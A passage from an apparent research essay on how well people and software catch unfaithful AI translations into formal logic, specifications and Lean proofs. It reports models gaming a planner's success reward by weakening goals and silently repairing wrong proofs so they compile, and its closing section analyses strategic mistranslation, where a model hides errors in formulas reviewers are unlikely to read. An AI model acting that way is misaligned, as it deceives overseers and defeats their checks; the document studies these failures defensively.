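But Ma and colleagues also measured how much of the human-written specifications each system covered. Using GPT-5, SpecSyn covered 76% and SpecGen 60%. If this was also true of the specifications the students rated, they gave similar scores to specifications that left out about a quarter of the content, two fifths of it, or none of it. The comparison is imperfect because the coverage figures are for all 50 programs in the benchmark. The students saw only 14 functions, chosen from those for which every system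 had produced something, and these may have been easier.

A rating is weaker evidence than a test because a rating has no right answer. A reader who has misunderstood a specification may still give it 5 out of 5, and the Python programmers' confidence shows how little such impressions can reveal. In a test, the students would have looked at a faulty version of a program and judged whether the specification ruled it out. SpecSyn already generates altered programs to find weak specifications, so much of the material for such a test exists.

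### Explanations, examples and counterexamples

The simplest reading aid is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. Kaufman and Murali tested this by adding comments to some of the assertions. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others were too strict, too loose or otherwise wrong. Overall, the comments did not improve accuracy. Readers who saw poor comments were less accurate than readers who saw good ones, and more confident than readers who saw none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

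The English text in the capture-the-flag experiment was also a back-translation, and it made no significant difference either. Even with a perfect back-translation, the reader still has to work out what the statement allows. Back-translation could still help people who can't read formulas take part in an audit, if there were some way to know that it was correct. A program can also compare the back-translation with the original text.

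Concrete cases look more promising. TiCoder's questions about particular inputs roughly doubled the share of developers who judged AI-written code correctly, but drawing routes made no significant difference for the robot game's players. This may be because TiCoder chooses revealing cases for its users, while the players had to find their own, but that is only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

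Several groups have proposed aids of this kind for formal statements. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show auditors borderline cases that only just satisfy a rule. For the flag formula, one such case might be a route on which the robot meets its opponent at step 12. Greenman and colleagues think some misreadings might have disappeared if they had asked for one sequence of events that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Siu and colleagues propose having people choose the valid specification from several, so that they can't simply approve whatever they are shown. None of these proposals came with a test on readers.

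Language models could supply many of the cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) examines whether models can write examples that a specification should accept and others that it should reject. If only students can enrol in courses, for example, the specification should reject a case in which a professor is enrolled. The study doesn't measure whether seeing these test cases makes people better at auditing specifications.

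Asking people for objections as well as scores may also help. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten participants assessed specifications that language models had drawn from food-safety law. Of their 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems, and every participant raised at least three. But without an answer key, nobody can tell how many of the problems were real or how many the participants missed.

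Another option is to train readers, and Greenman and colleagues offer a free online tutor for linear temporal logic. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who may be better auditors than logicians are because their work involves looking for exceptions and loopholes.

### Reading formulas or reading prose

These results would matter less if people were even worse at checking the prose reasoning that formal statements are supposed to replace, but none of the experiments compared the two. The closest is the capture-the-flag experiment, in which people did about equally well with formulas and with English. However, the English was a line-by-line translation of the formulas, not an argument leading to a conclusion.

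A direct test would give two groups the same questions and answers, some of them wrong. One group would read a model's reasoning in prose, and the other would read the formal statements an executor had used to derive the answer. For each wrong answer, both versions would contain the same misunderstanding, such as the reversed rule about contractors. The prose could also contain mistakes of inference that the executor would have prevented. The researchers would compare how many errors each group caught per hour and how often it rejected correct answers.

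It is hard to predict whether readers would catch more errors in formal statements or in the prose reasoning they replace. Prose can persuade readers of a conclusion as they go along, which a list of premises does not do. But prose often repeats an assumption in several ways, which gives readers more chances to notice that it is wrong. Until someone tests this, the claim that formal statements are easier to audit rests mainly on their sometimes being shorter.

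## How far machines can catch mistranslations

If software could catch most unfaithful translations, people would have far less to read, and their weaknesses as readers would matter less. In 2026, researchers published several methods for catching them. Each finds errors that an executor accepts, but each needs a substitute for the original meaning, usually another language model's reading of the text.

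### Why a successful run is weak evidence

The easiest signal to check is whether the executor succeeds. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading that signal can be. In its tests, a language model translates a planning task, such as rearranging blocks, into a formal description of the possible actions, the starting position and the goal. A program called a planner then searches for actions that reach the goal.

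The planner works only from the formal description, so a translation that leaves out part of the goal makes the task easier. For example, if a request to put block A on B and B on C were translated as just "put A on B", the planner would find a plan and report success.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the translations with reference versions of the tasks.

| System | Tasks the planner solved | Solved and true to the request | Share of solved tasks that were unfaithful |
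|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P, which prompts a model to translate | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Model trained only on the planner's success | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Model trained to translate, predict success and repair | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on success alone raised the number of solved tasks but lowered the number solved faithfully. Weakened goals made up 38% of unfaithful translations by the model trained this way, compared with 31% for LLM+P. The LLM+P figures come from GPT-4o, but LLM+P did about as well (34.8% solved and 27.1% solved faithfully) with Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that the researchers trained.

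The third system did much better, although its training signal also came only from the planner. Zhang and colleagues argue that using one model for all three jobs leaves it less room to game the reward. They may be right, but their evidence comes from four simple planning domains and old models. The first two rows are the safer guide to what happens when a developer treats a successful run as proof of a good translation.

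### Round-trip checking

One way to look for mistranslation is to translate a formula back into words and then into logic again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this in four steps:

1. A model translates the original sentence into a formula.
2. In a separate call, a model puts that formula into English without seeing the original sentence.
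3. In a third call, a model translates the new English sentence into a second formula.
4. A solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other is false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the translation passes.

They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. When a rule failed, the model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and redid it, up to three times. This raised the pass rate to between 79% and 86%.

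To test whether rules that passed the check had kept their meaning, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with the English version from step 2, using a small language-inference model, which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The model flagged serious drift in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often among rules that failed the check as among rules that passed. For GPT-5.2 on traffic law, it flagged 34.6% of failing rules and 13.7% of passing ones. Across all the repair methods they tried, about 16% of passing rules still drifted.

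These percentages aren't true error rates, because inference models of this kind also make mistakes and tend to rely too much on shared words. One of the researchers therefore judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed, and the other four each had a detail wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms about the first formula, so a person would still have to review a lot of correct translations.

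The contractor example shows why a pass can also be misleading. Suppose step 1 translates the escort rule into the reversed formula. If the model does step 2 well, it writes "Every contractor with an escort is in the lab." If it also does step 3 well, it returns the same formula, and the rule passes. The check doesn't use the original sentence after step 1, so the solver only compares the wrong formula with itself.

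Now suppose the model makes a mistake in step 2. It silently corrects the faulty formula to fit a sensible access rule and writes "Every contractor in the lab has an escort." Step 3 then gives the correct formula, and the solver finds a situation where the two formulas disagree, such as an escorted contractor in the canteen. The check exposes the original mistranslation only because the model also mistranslated the formula in step 2.

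If steps 2 and 3 were perfect, every formula would pass, however badly it translated the original. The check is still informative in practice, probably because the same rules are hard to translate at every step. Exceptions, for instance, were among the hardest patterns to repair. The model would restate an exception as a positive rule in step 2 and then encode the opposite meaning in step 3. But as models get better at steps 2 and 3, a pass may become weaker evidence that the first translation is correct.

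Comparing the English from step 2 with the original sentence would avoid this problem. But no solver can judge whether two English sentences mean the same thing, so someone or something else would have to.

### Semantic probes

Another approach is to test what a formal statement implies. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, meaning a point *x* where the function is at least as high as at every other point *y*. A mistranslation might say that for every *y* there is an *x* where the function is at least as high as at *y*. That is true of any function, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would not show that the function has a maximum.

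In the method, a model first writes short statements, called probes, from the original English, some of which should follow from the theorem and some of which should not. A model translates the probes into Lean, and Lean's automatic tools try for up to 30 seconds per probe to establish how it relates to the candidate translation. If too many results differ from those expected from the original, the system rejects the candidate or refers it to a person.

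To get more revealing probes, the system damages the original statement in a known way, such as by dropping a condition, then asks the model for probes that distinguish the damaged version from the original. For the contractor rule, a good probe would be "If Dana is a contractor in the lab, Dana has an escort," which follows from the correct formula but not from the reversed one.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements. It caught 89.6% of the unfaithful translations while wrongly flagging 3% of the faithful ones. A language model that judged the translations directly caught 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate, and testing whether the statements were provable caught 41.2%. But the benchmark's errors were introduced deliberately and were of the same kinds that the probes target, which favors the method.

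A second test, on 384 translations in which a model had made its own mistakes, gives better evidence that probes work. The method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The direct judge's agreement with experts was only 0.58, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

Probes can also guide the translation itself. The translator wrote four versions of each statement, and the system used probes to choose the best one. If none was good enough, the system gave the translator a revealing probe as a hint and asked it to try again. This cut the share of unfaithful translations from 19.4% to 10.3%. With eight versions, the share fell to 8.7%, which still left about one translation in eleven unfaithful.

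Adding probes may help less than the method's theory implies. If each probe independently exposes an error with probability α, the chance that *k* probes all miss it is (1 − α)ᵏ. For errors about the type of a mathematical object, Mohammad and Sheikh estimate α at about 0.31, so eight independent probes would expose 95% of them. With a budget of 32 probes spread over four kinds of error, the system caught only 66%. Part of the shortfall may arise because a single unexpected result isn't always enough to raise an alarm. A shortfall would also be expected if probes written by the same model tend to miss the same errors.

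One of Mohammad and Sheikh's case studies is more worrying than they suggest. In the original theorem, if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, it never sends two different elements to the same one. The translation replaced groups, in which every element has an inverse, with monoids, which don't need inverses. Every probe gave the expected result, and they treat the change as a difference of convention.

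But the theorem is false for monoids. Adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers gives 0 only for (0, 0), yet it gives 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). The probes had therefore missed a change from a true theorem to a false one. A separate comparison of the terms in the two statements flagged it.

### Joint proof

If a question has exactly one answer, its formal statement can be checked without relying on anyone's reading of it. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an automatic test.

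In one example, some children share 12 candies and each gets 4, so there must be 3 children. The translation leaves out the 4 and requires only that the number of children divide 12, so Lean accepts 6 as well as 3.

A model writes the formal statement with one of several candidate answers filled in, and the system replaces that answer with a blank. A second model, trained for this task, picks answers for which it can write a proof. Its training rewards it most for a single proof that works with two different answers. Lean checks the proof with each answer.

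Lin and colleagues applied the test to competition and textbook mathematics problems. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of 11 of 626 problems (1.8%) and 5.4% of translations by three smaller open-weight models.

The true error rates are almost certainly higher. The test can expose a bad statement only if the prover finds proofs for two answers, and for the open-weight models Lean accepted even one answer for only 46% of the statements. The test also misses errors that leave a single wrong answer. If the translation had given each child 3 candies, the only provable answer would have been 4, and the test would not have detected the error.

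The results also show that an accepted proof can be weaker evidence of a faithful translation when the problem is harder. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition, Lean accepted an answer for about 20% of the open-weight models' statements. The test flagged 12% of all the statements, so at least three in five of those with an accepted answer were wrong. The equivalent share for an easier set of problems was about 9%. A faithful statement of a hard problem is hard to prove, but a mistake in translation can make it easy. The provers were small, and a stronger one would prove more of the faithful statements, but the same effect could reappear on problems at the limit of its ability.

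### Testing specifications against programs

For software, known outputs can provide evidence about a specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examines specifications for short Java programs. Each specification can have a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs.

Their tool takes an input and the correct output from a trusted reference program. It uses a verifier to try to prove either that the specification accepts this pair or that it rejects it. It then checks whether the specification rejects altered outputs, as in the test that exposed the faulty list specification in Lahiri's example. It also checks whether the precondition admits valid inputs and excludes inputs that make the program fail.

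One model wrote a specification for a program that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. The specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed. It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier accepted the specification because the real program never violated it.

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by language models.

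- 22.7% had no postcondition, so they allowed any output.
- 5.6% came with code that the model had changed.
- 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates, had the highest acceptance rate, at 94% on one benchmark. But in 91% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so no program could violate the specification.

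The test results can help a model improve its specifications. When the coding agent Codex could consult the tool, the share of tasks with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on a harder one. The researchers measured this with tests the agent had not seen. Claude Code and the researchers' own agent improved less, and both submitted fewer specifications that the verifier could prove.

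This approach requires a correct reference program, which an overseer often doesn't have. It also covers only the behavior the tests exercise. When two experienced Java programmers judged whether 100 specifications were adequate, the tool's result matched their judgment on 67.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, study the harder case in which the program itself may be wrong. They gave three models the written requirements and code for 903 faulty C programs without saying that the code had bugs. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject such a program.

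All three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, which may have hurt the results. They judged faithfulness by running the programs on known test cases with the specification switched on. They could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been good.

The verifier accepted 33 of the 903 faulty programs under GPT-5.5's specifications. In 27 cases, GPT-5.5 had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and in the other 6 the specification was too weak to expose it. That false acceptance rate is low, but the verifier also accepted only 126 of 500 correct programs under GPT-5.5's specifications. About a fifth of the accepted programs were therefore faulty, compared with nearly two thirds of the whole collection.

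Repeated feedback only partly solved the problem. GPT-5.5's rate of faithful specifications peaked after one round of repair and then fell. When a proof fails, either the specification or the program may be wrong. If the program is wrong but the model treats it as correct, the model will rewrite the specification to match the bug.

Wang and colleagues also tried HoarePrompt, which has a model reason about a program in ordinary language. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones with this method. The formal route accepted somewhat fewer faulty programs but far fewer correct ones. In this experiment, an unverified judgment in prose was more useful for telling correct programs from faulty ones than a machine-checked proof based on an unreliable translation.

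### Comparing several translations

Another option is to have several models translate the same text and send any disagreements to a person. Amrollahi and colleagues describe an earlier mathematics system by Li and colleagues that generated several formal versions of a statement, then chose one based on how well the versions agreed and how closely each matched the original when translated back.

Comparing two translators' outputs catches fewer errors when the translators make the same mistakes. If each translator is wrong on 10% of sentences and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of sentences, so at most about 1.2% of the translations they agree on will be wrong.

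Suppose instead that half of each translator's errors come from a misreading they share, so that they make the same mistake on 5% of sentences. They will agree on about 90% of sentences, and about 5.5% of those translations will be wrong. A person will have to read only the other 10%, but most of the remaining errors will be among the translations nobody reads.

Adding translators with the same misreading slightly raises the error rate among agreed translations. If five had to agree, about 6.5% of the agreed translations would be wrong, because separate slips would prevent many correct agreements but the shared mistakes would remain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why agreement is strong evidence only if the translators have different weaknesses.

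### Shared errors among judges

The same problem arises when language models judge a translation. Measuring it requires a set of translations known to be wrong, which researchers rarely have. Joint proof provides such a set. Lin and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra whether each of the 225 statements their test had flagged was faithful to the original problem.

| | GPT-6 Astra: faithful | GPT-6 Astra: unfaithful | GPT-6 Astra: uncertain |
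|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash: faithful | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash: unfaithful | 0 | 187 | 1 |

At least one of the judges recognized 92% of the bad statements. But Gemini 3.7 Flash approved all 17 bad statements that GPT-6 Astra approved, so using Gemini as a second judge would not have caught any of the errors GPT-6 Astra missed. If their mistakes had been independent, Gemini would be expected to approve only about three of those 17.

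Both judges changed all 17 verdicts when the researchers told them that Lean had accepted two answers, so evidence from the executor can overturn a mistake that two models share. But the follow-up question largely revealed the right verdict, so the result isn't evidence that the judges could have found the mistakes with more thought.

The test included no faithful translations, so it can't show how often these judges would reject one. The mistakes were also accidental, and a mistranslation written to get past a judge could be harder to catch.

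A judge's verdict can also depend heavily on the wording of its prompt. In the round-trip experiment, GPT-5.2 attributed 84% of the failures on traffic rules to step 1 when the prompt told it to examine that step first, but only 9% of the same failures when the prompt told it to consider all the steps together.

Round-trip checking and semantic probes therefore shift some of the unverified work to other models. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but a model wrote both. Lean can prove that a probe follows from a formal statement, but whether it should follow is a model's judgment. If that model misinterprets "unless" in the same way as the translator, the mistranslation may pass the probes.

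Joint proof and specification testing depend less on such judgments because they use other evidence: the fact that a question has one answer, or the outputs of a trusted program. This evidence isn't always available, but a language model's misreading cannot change it. The lab's visitor log could provide similar evidence for the contractor rule. If it records an escorted contractor spending the whole visit in the canteen, the reversed formula is wrong, no matter how many models have approved it.

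## Whether the check covers the reasoning or only the result

An overseer may want to know that a conclusion is true, or that the argument given for it is sound. In ordinary mathematics, readers learn both by checking the written proof. A proof checker may establish only that the conclusion is true. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of a statement that says exactly what its author meant, the theorem holds, but that proof may not be the one people have read, so the argument they read may remain unchecked.

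### A wrong proof that passes

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with school algebra. Their theorem is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately bad proof, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. The other claim is wrong too, since *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1.

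GPT-6 Astra was asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, meaning Lean accepts it. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When *x* is at least −1, *x* + 1 isn't negative, and a square never is, so the theorem follows. Anyone who read the bad proof and then heard that Lean had accepted a formalization of it would probably conclude that the bad proof was right.

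The request was impossible to fulfill, because a faithful Lean version of a wrong proof doesn't compile. Repairing the proof and pointing out the repair would be helpful. But the repaired proof compiles whether or not anyone mentions the repair.

The model can also replace a correct proof with a different one. Bastounis and colleagues gave it a valid proof that if *A* is a symmetric matrix (a square table of numbers that stays the same when flipped across its diagonal), the diagonal entries of *A*² never add up to less than zero. The written proof first changes coordinates so that *A* has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The model's Lean proof skipped that step and used the fact that the total equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in *A*. The Lean proof is also valid, but checking it gives no evidence that the written proof changed coordinates correctly.

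These substitutions follow naturally from how models formalize proofs. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, Lean checks the draft, and the model revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the two arguments. If the written proof contains a real error, Lean can accept the draft only if it departs from the written argument, which is when readers most need a warning.

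### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same thing happened, less dramatically, in one of the best-known AI proofs. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop unbounded speeds in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a large group of AI agents reached the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

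The Lean code proves two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the prize problem, one for unbounded space and one for a space that repeats periodically, and anyone can check it with comparator. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They dispute only whether the Lean code follows the written argument.

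Their main example is Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper. Given a function *F* of two variables, the lemma finds a function whose derivative in a certain direction is *F*, and it limits how large the new function and its derivatives can be. To control the first *m* derivatives of the new function, the paper's version needs bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs bounds on the first *m* + 5.

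The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both proofs break *F* into waves of different frequencies. Each bounded derivative of *F* shrinks the high-frequency waves by a factor of roughly 1/|*k*|, where |*k*| is the frequency. Controlling *m* derivatives of the new function uses *m* of these factors, and reversing the differentiation uses one more.

| | Derivatives of *F* needed | Factors used up | Size of the terms in the series |
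|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper | *m* + 4 | *m* + 1 | About 1/\|*k*\|³ |
| Lean code | *m* + 5 | *m* + 1 | About 1/\|*k*\|⁴ |

In two dimensions, a series of this kind converges whenever the exponent is greater than 2, so both versions should work and the paper's lemma looks right. But that conclusion comes from ordinary mathematical review, by reading the argument and counting powers, and the Lean theorem doesn't confirm it. The weaker version was enough for the final theorem, presumably because the functions involved are smooth and so always have another derivative to use.

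Another, more serious mismatch is in the paper's proof that two solutions to the same problem must be identical, which requires a bound on a pressure term. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses other inequalities in place of a result that the paper cites from the literature. The Lean bound isn't weaker in every way, since it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

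GPT-6 Astra reported each of these mismatches in a little over three minutes, so models may be quite useful for comparing written and formal proofs. But the prompts named the passage and stated the researchers' concern, and confirming the answers by hand was slow. The paper runs to more than 120 pages, and two examples can't show how much of the rest differs from the Lean code or whether any of the differences hides a mistake.

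This is consistent with OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, which describes its code as formalizations of the paper's "results". Choosing an estimate that is easier to formalize is sensible if the aim is to prove the theorem. Quanta Magazine also reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and that confidence is justified. But The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the code "a formalisation of the argument", which is inaccurate for at least these two passages.

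### Harder than the halting problem

Translating a whole text faithfully is harder than finding a Lean proof of one theorem, because every definition, statement and argument has to keep its meaning. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can do this for every text. They compare the task with the halting problem of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, which no program can solve in all cases.

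The argument starts with a peculiar textbook whose author picks an equation containing a number *n* and some unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that, obviously, (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists. The equation *x* + *y* = *n*, for example, always has the solution *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so there is no smallest *n* without a solution, and neither *N* nor *r* exists. Bastounis and colleagues nevertheless give a Lean version that compiles. Lean's operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so *N* becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1. The code then proves a true fact about the number 1 that is not in the textbook.

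To avoid such mistakes in general, a translator would have to work out whether *N* exists for any equation the author might pick. With a device that solves the halting problem, the translator could check whether the equation has a solution when *n* is 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. This search will find *N* if it exists but will never end if it doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, even with the device, no other method always works either once the equations can have nine or more unknowns. They then build versions that are harder still, without limit, which is why they informally describe faithful autoformalization as "harder than any computational problem".

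This worst-case result shows that no translator can handle every text if it must always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists. It doesn't give an error rate for ordinary texts, which rarely hide an unsolvable problem inside a definition. Programmers can prove that particular programs halt despite the halting problem, and the equation *x* + *y* = *n* takes only a moment to deal with. Human translators would also get stuck on the hardest cases.

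The result also depends on what counts as a faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues want the translator to refrain if *N* doesn't exist. The translator could instead write "*N* exists" as an explicit claim and leave it unproved. The formal text would then be false whenever the original was mistaken, and the translator wouldn't have to know whether it was. Much of the difficulty in their example seems to come from deciding whether the text is right, which is a different job from translating it.

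A practical failure they recount is more informative about current systems. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to their paper, 56% of the target statements in one book were formalized, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checks for faithfulness. Forum complaints about some of the books don't establish an error rate for the whole library, but all of the code, including the faulty statements, had compiled.

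### How often translators hide mistakes

The polynomial example is a single case, but *FaithformBench* tests the same behavior on a large scale. The behavior matters because some researchers want to check a model's chain of thought by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it, which is useful only if a wrong step stays wrong in translation.

The benchmark splits 1,179 mathematics solutions, which human experts had found free of errors, into 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 altered each step to make it false but plausible, for example by changing a sign or a coefficient. Three models judged whether the alterations had worked and approved 97.8% on average. People who labelled a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments about 96% of the time.

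Each system under test translated both versions of every step. An automatic prover then tried to prove each translation and also to prove its opposite. The original step should turn out to be provable and the altered one refutable, so the test needs no human-written Lean to compare against. The researchers distinguish three kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | A valid step becomes a false formal statement | The step says that the cubes of an equation's three roots add up to 3. The translation keeps only the fact that the roots multiply to 1, so 1, −1 and −1 is a counterexample. |
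| Silent correction | An invalid step becomes a true formal statement | The altered step says that 2 × 54 = 118. The translation says 108. |
| Semantic drift | The formal statement is true or false as it should be, but means something else | Every valid step becomes "0 = 0" and every invalid step becomes "0 = 1". |

The test can't detect semantic drift, and the absurd translator in the last row would get a perfect score, so a good score is only weak evidence that a translation is faithful. A bad score is still strong evidence that it is unfaithful.

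The eight systems included four small models trained specifically to translate mathematics into Lean. All four often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best of them at keeping valid steps valid, but it was also the most prone to silent correction on the three harder of the four problem sets. The researchers think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean.

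One comparison suggests that a better grasp of mathematics can make the problem worse. When a simple program, rather than GPT-5.2, altered the steps, the share of altered steps that Goedel made provable rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. The researchers attribute this to cruder errors being easier for a strong model to notice and fix. Some of the program's alterations left a step true, such as changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd". That probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the share rose by at most five points for the other three systems.

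The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hid fewer mistakes. This may be partly because their prompt told them not to correct errors and to expect Lean to reject false statements. Newer models have since replaced these four, but a newer model can still repair an argument when asked for code that compiles, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial proof.

"Silent correction" is a slightly misleading name, because many of the examples correct nothing:

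- One altered step said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 45. A model called Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible premise implies anything.
- Another said that a customer's change equals the amount paid *plus* the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation a hypothesis and then concluded it from itself.
- GPT-5.2 translated a false claim that a line segment is 12 units long as "12 = 12".

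In each case the mistake remains in the written reasoning, and Lean accepts a proof of the formal version.

### Checking the written steps themselves

Some systems are designed to check the reasoning people read. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent translation from hiding mistakes in that reasoning. One model reads only the question and lists the facts, assumptions and constraints. Another then translates the written reasoning into a sequence of small steps. Having the list already makes it harder for the second model to leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. A program recomputes calculations and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones, and a language model judges whatever the program can't check.

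On written solutions to grade-school math problems, the system accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. About one accepted solution in ten contained an error. The system could be a useful filter, but it is much less reliable than a proof checker.

The share of the checking that a program can do also varies widely. For problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the program handled 80.7% of the checks on calculation steps. For stories about family relationships, it handled 2.8%, so almost all the checking depended on one model assessing another model's reasoning.

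Even a perfect check of this kind would not show whether the written steps produced the answer, because a model can reach its answer first and then write a correct derivation.

### When the written account matters

How much this matters depends on how people use the written account. In a pure translate-then-execute system, someone could delete the model's English explanation without changing the answer or the evidence for it. Similarly, someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down can read the theorem statement and ignore OpenAI's paper.

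Other readers need the paper. A mathematician might want to use Lemma 8.6 on a function with only *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, and the Lean code doesn't cover that case. Many mathematicians also care more about the ideas in a proof than about knowing that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a wrong written proof, accepted because of a Lean check, would mislead these readers and contaminate future models' training data. They want such papers to go through normal peer review, which seems right for any paper whose argument people intend to learn from or build on.

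The same problem could arise outside mathematics, as in the lab with the escort rule. Suppose that Lee, a contractor, was in the lab, and a manager asks whether Lee had an escort. The solver derives "yes" from the correct formula. The model then explains, "Yes, the front desk recorded an escort," but no such record exists. The solver's answer rests entirely on the assumption that people follow the rule. If the manager asked because they suspected people were breaking it, the invented explanation would do real damage, even though the formula was right and the solver made no mistake.

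A system could avoid this by showing people the derivation itself, or by writing the explanation from the derivation. In Lee's case, the answer would be "Yes, assuming that everyone followed the escort rule", which a manager could judge at once. This is much harder for a long Lean proof, because the translation back into English needs its own check for faithfulness, as Bastounis and colleagues point out.

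Another option is to formalize more of the written argument. A trusted person could state Lemma 8.6 in Lean with four extra derivatives, as in the paper, and require a proof of that statement. This would settle whether the lemma is true, but not whether the paper's proof of it works. To check the paper's proof, someone would have to state each of its steps in Lean and compare every statement with the text. An overseer who wants to check all the reasoning in a 120-page paper this way would have to audit formal versions of most of its contents, and would lose nearly all the reading time that a short theorem statement saves.

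## Mistranslation that serves the model's goal

Most of the error rates reported so far come from translators with no goal that favors one answer over another. A translator whose goal favors a certain answer is a different problem, because its errors will fall where they serve that goal and where reviewers are least likely to look.

Suppose a model translates ten rules about the lab into formulas, and a reviewer has time to read only five but recognizes any mistake in them. If the model gets one formula wrong by accident, the reviewer will miss it half the time. Even a missed mistake may do no harm, because it may concern a rule that has nothing to do with Dana, or it may stop the solver from reaching any answer, in which case someone will probably investigate. A model whose goal is to have the solver place Dana in the lab will change only what that result requires. If it can predict which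 five formulas the reviewer will read, it can put the error among the other five. Choosing the five at random makes this harder, but real reviewers also approve many of the bad statements they read.

A low error rate in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will translate faithfully when it has a motive not to. It could translate 98% of test problems faithfully and still mistranslate the one access rule it had a reason to get wrong. Lean's manual is similarly cautious and groups unreviewed AI proofs with possibly malicious ones.

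### Error, selection and strategy

A convenient mistranslation can be an honest error, where the model misread the sentence and the misreading happened to help. It can also result from selection without intent, where the model's translations vary and something else, such as a retry loop, keeps those that lead to a proof. In strategic mistranslation, the model itself chooses an unfaithful version because that version serves one of its goals.

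Nobody can tell from a single formula which of these happened, because the reversed escort rule looks the same in every case. Many translations together might show a pattern.

| Cause | Do the model's first drafts depend on the answer it would like? | Do the accepted translations lean toward ones that can be proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Only by chance |
| Selection without intent | No | Yes |
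| Strategic mistranslation | Yes | Yes |

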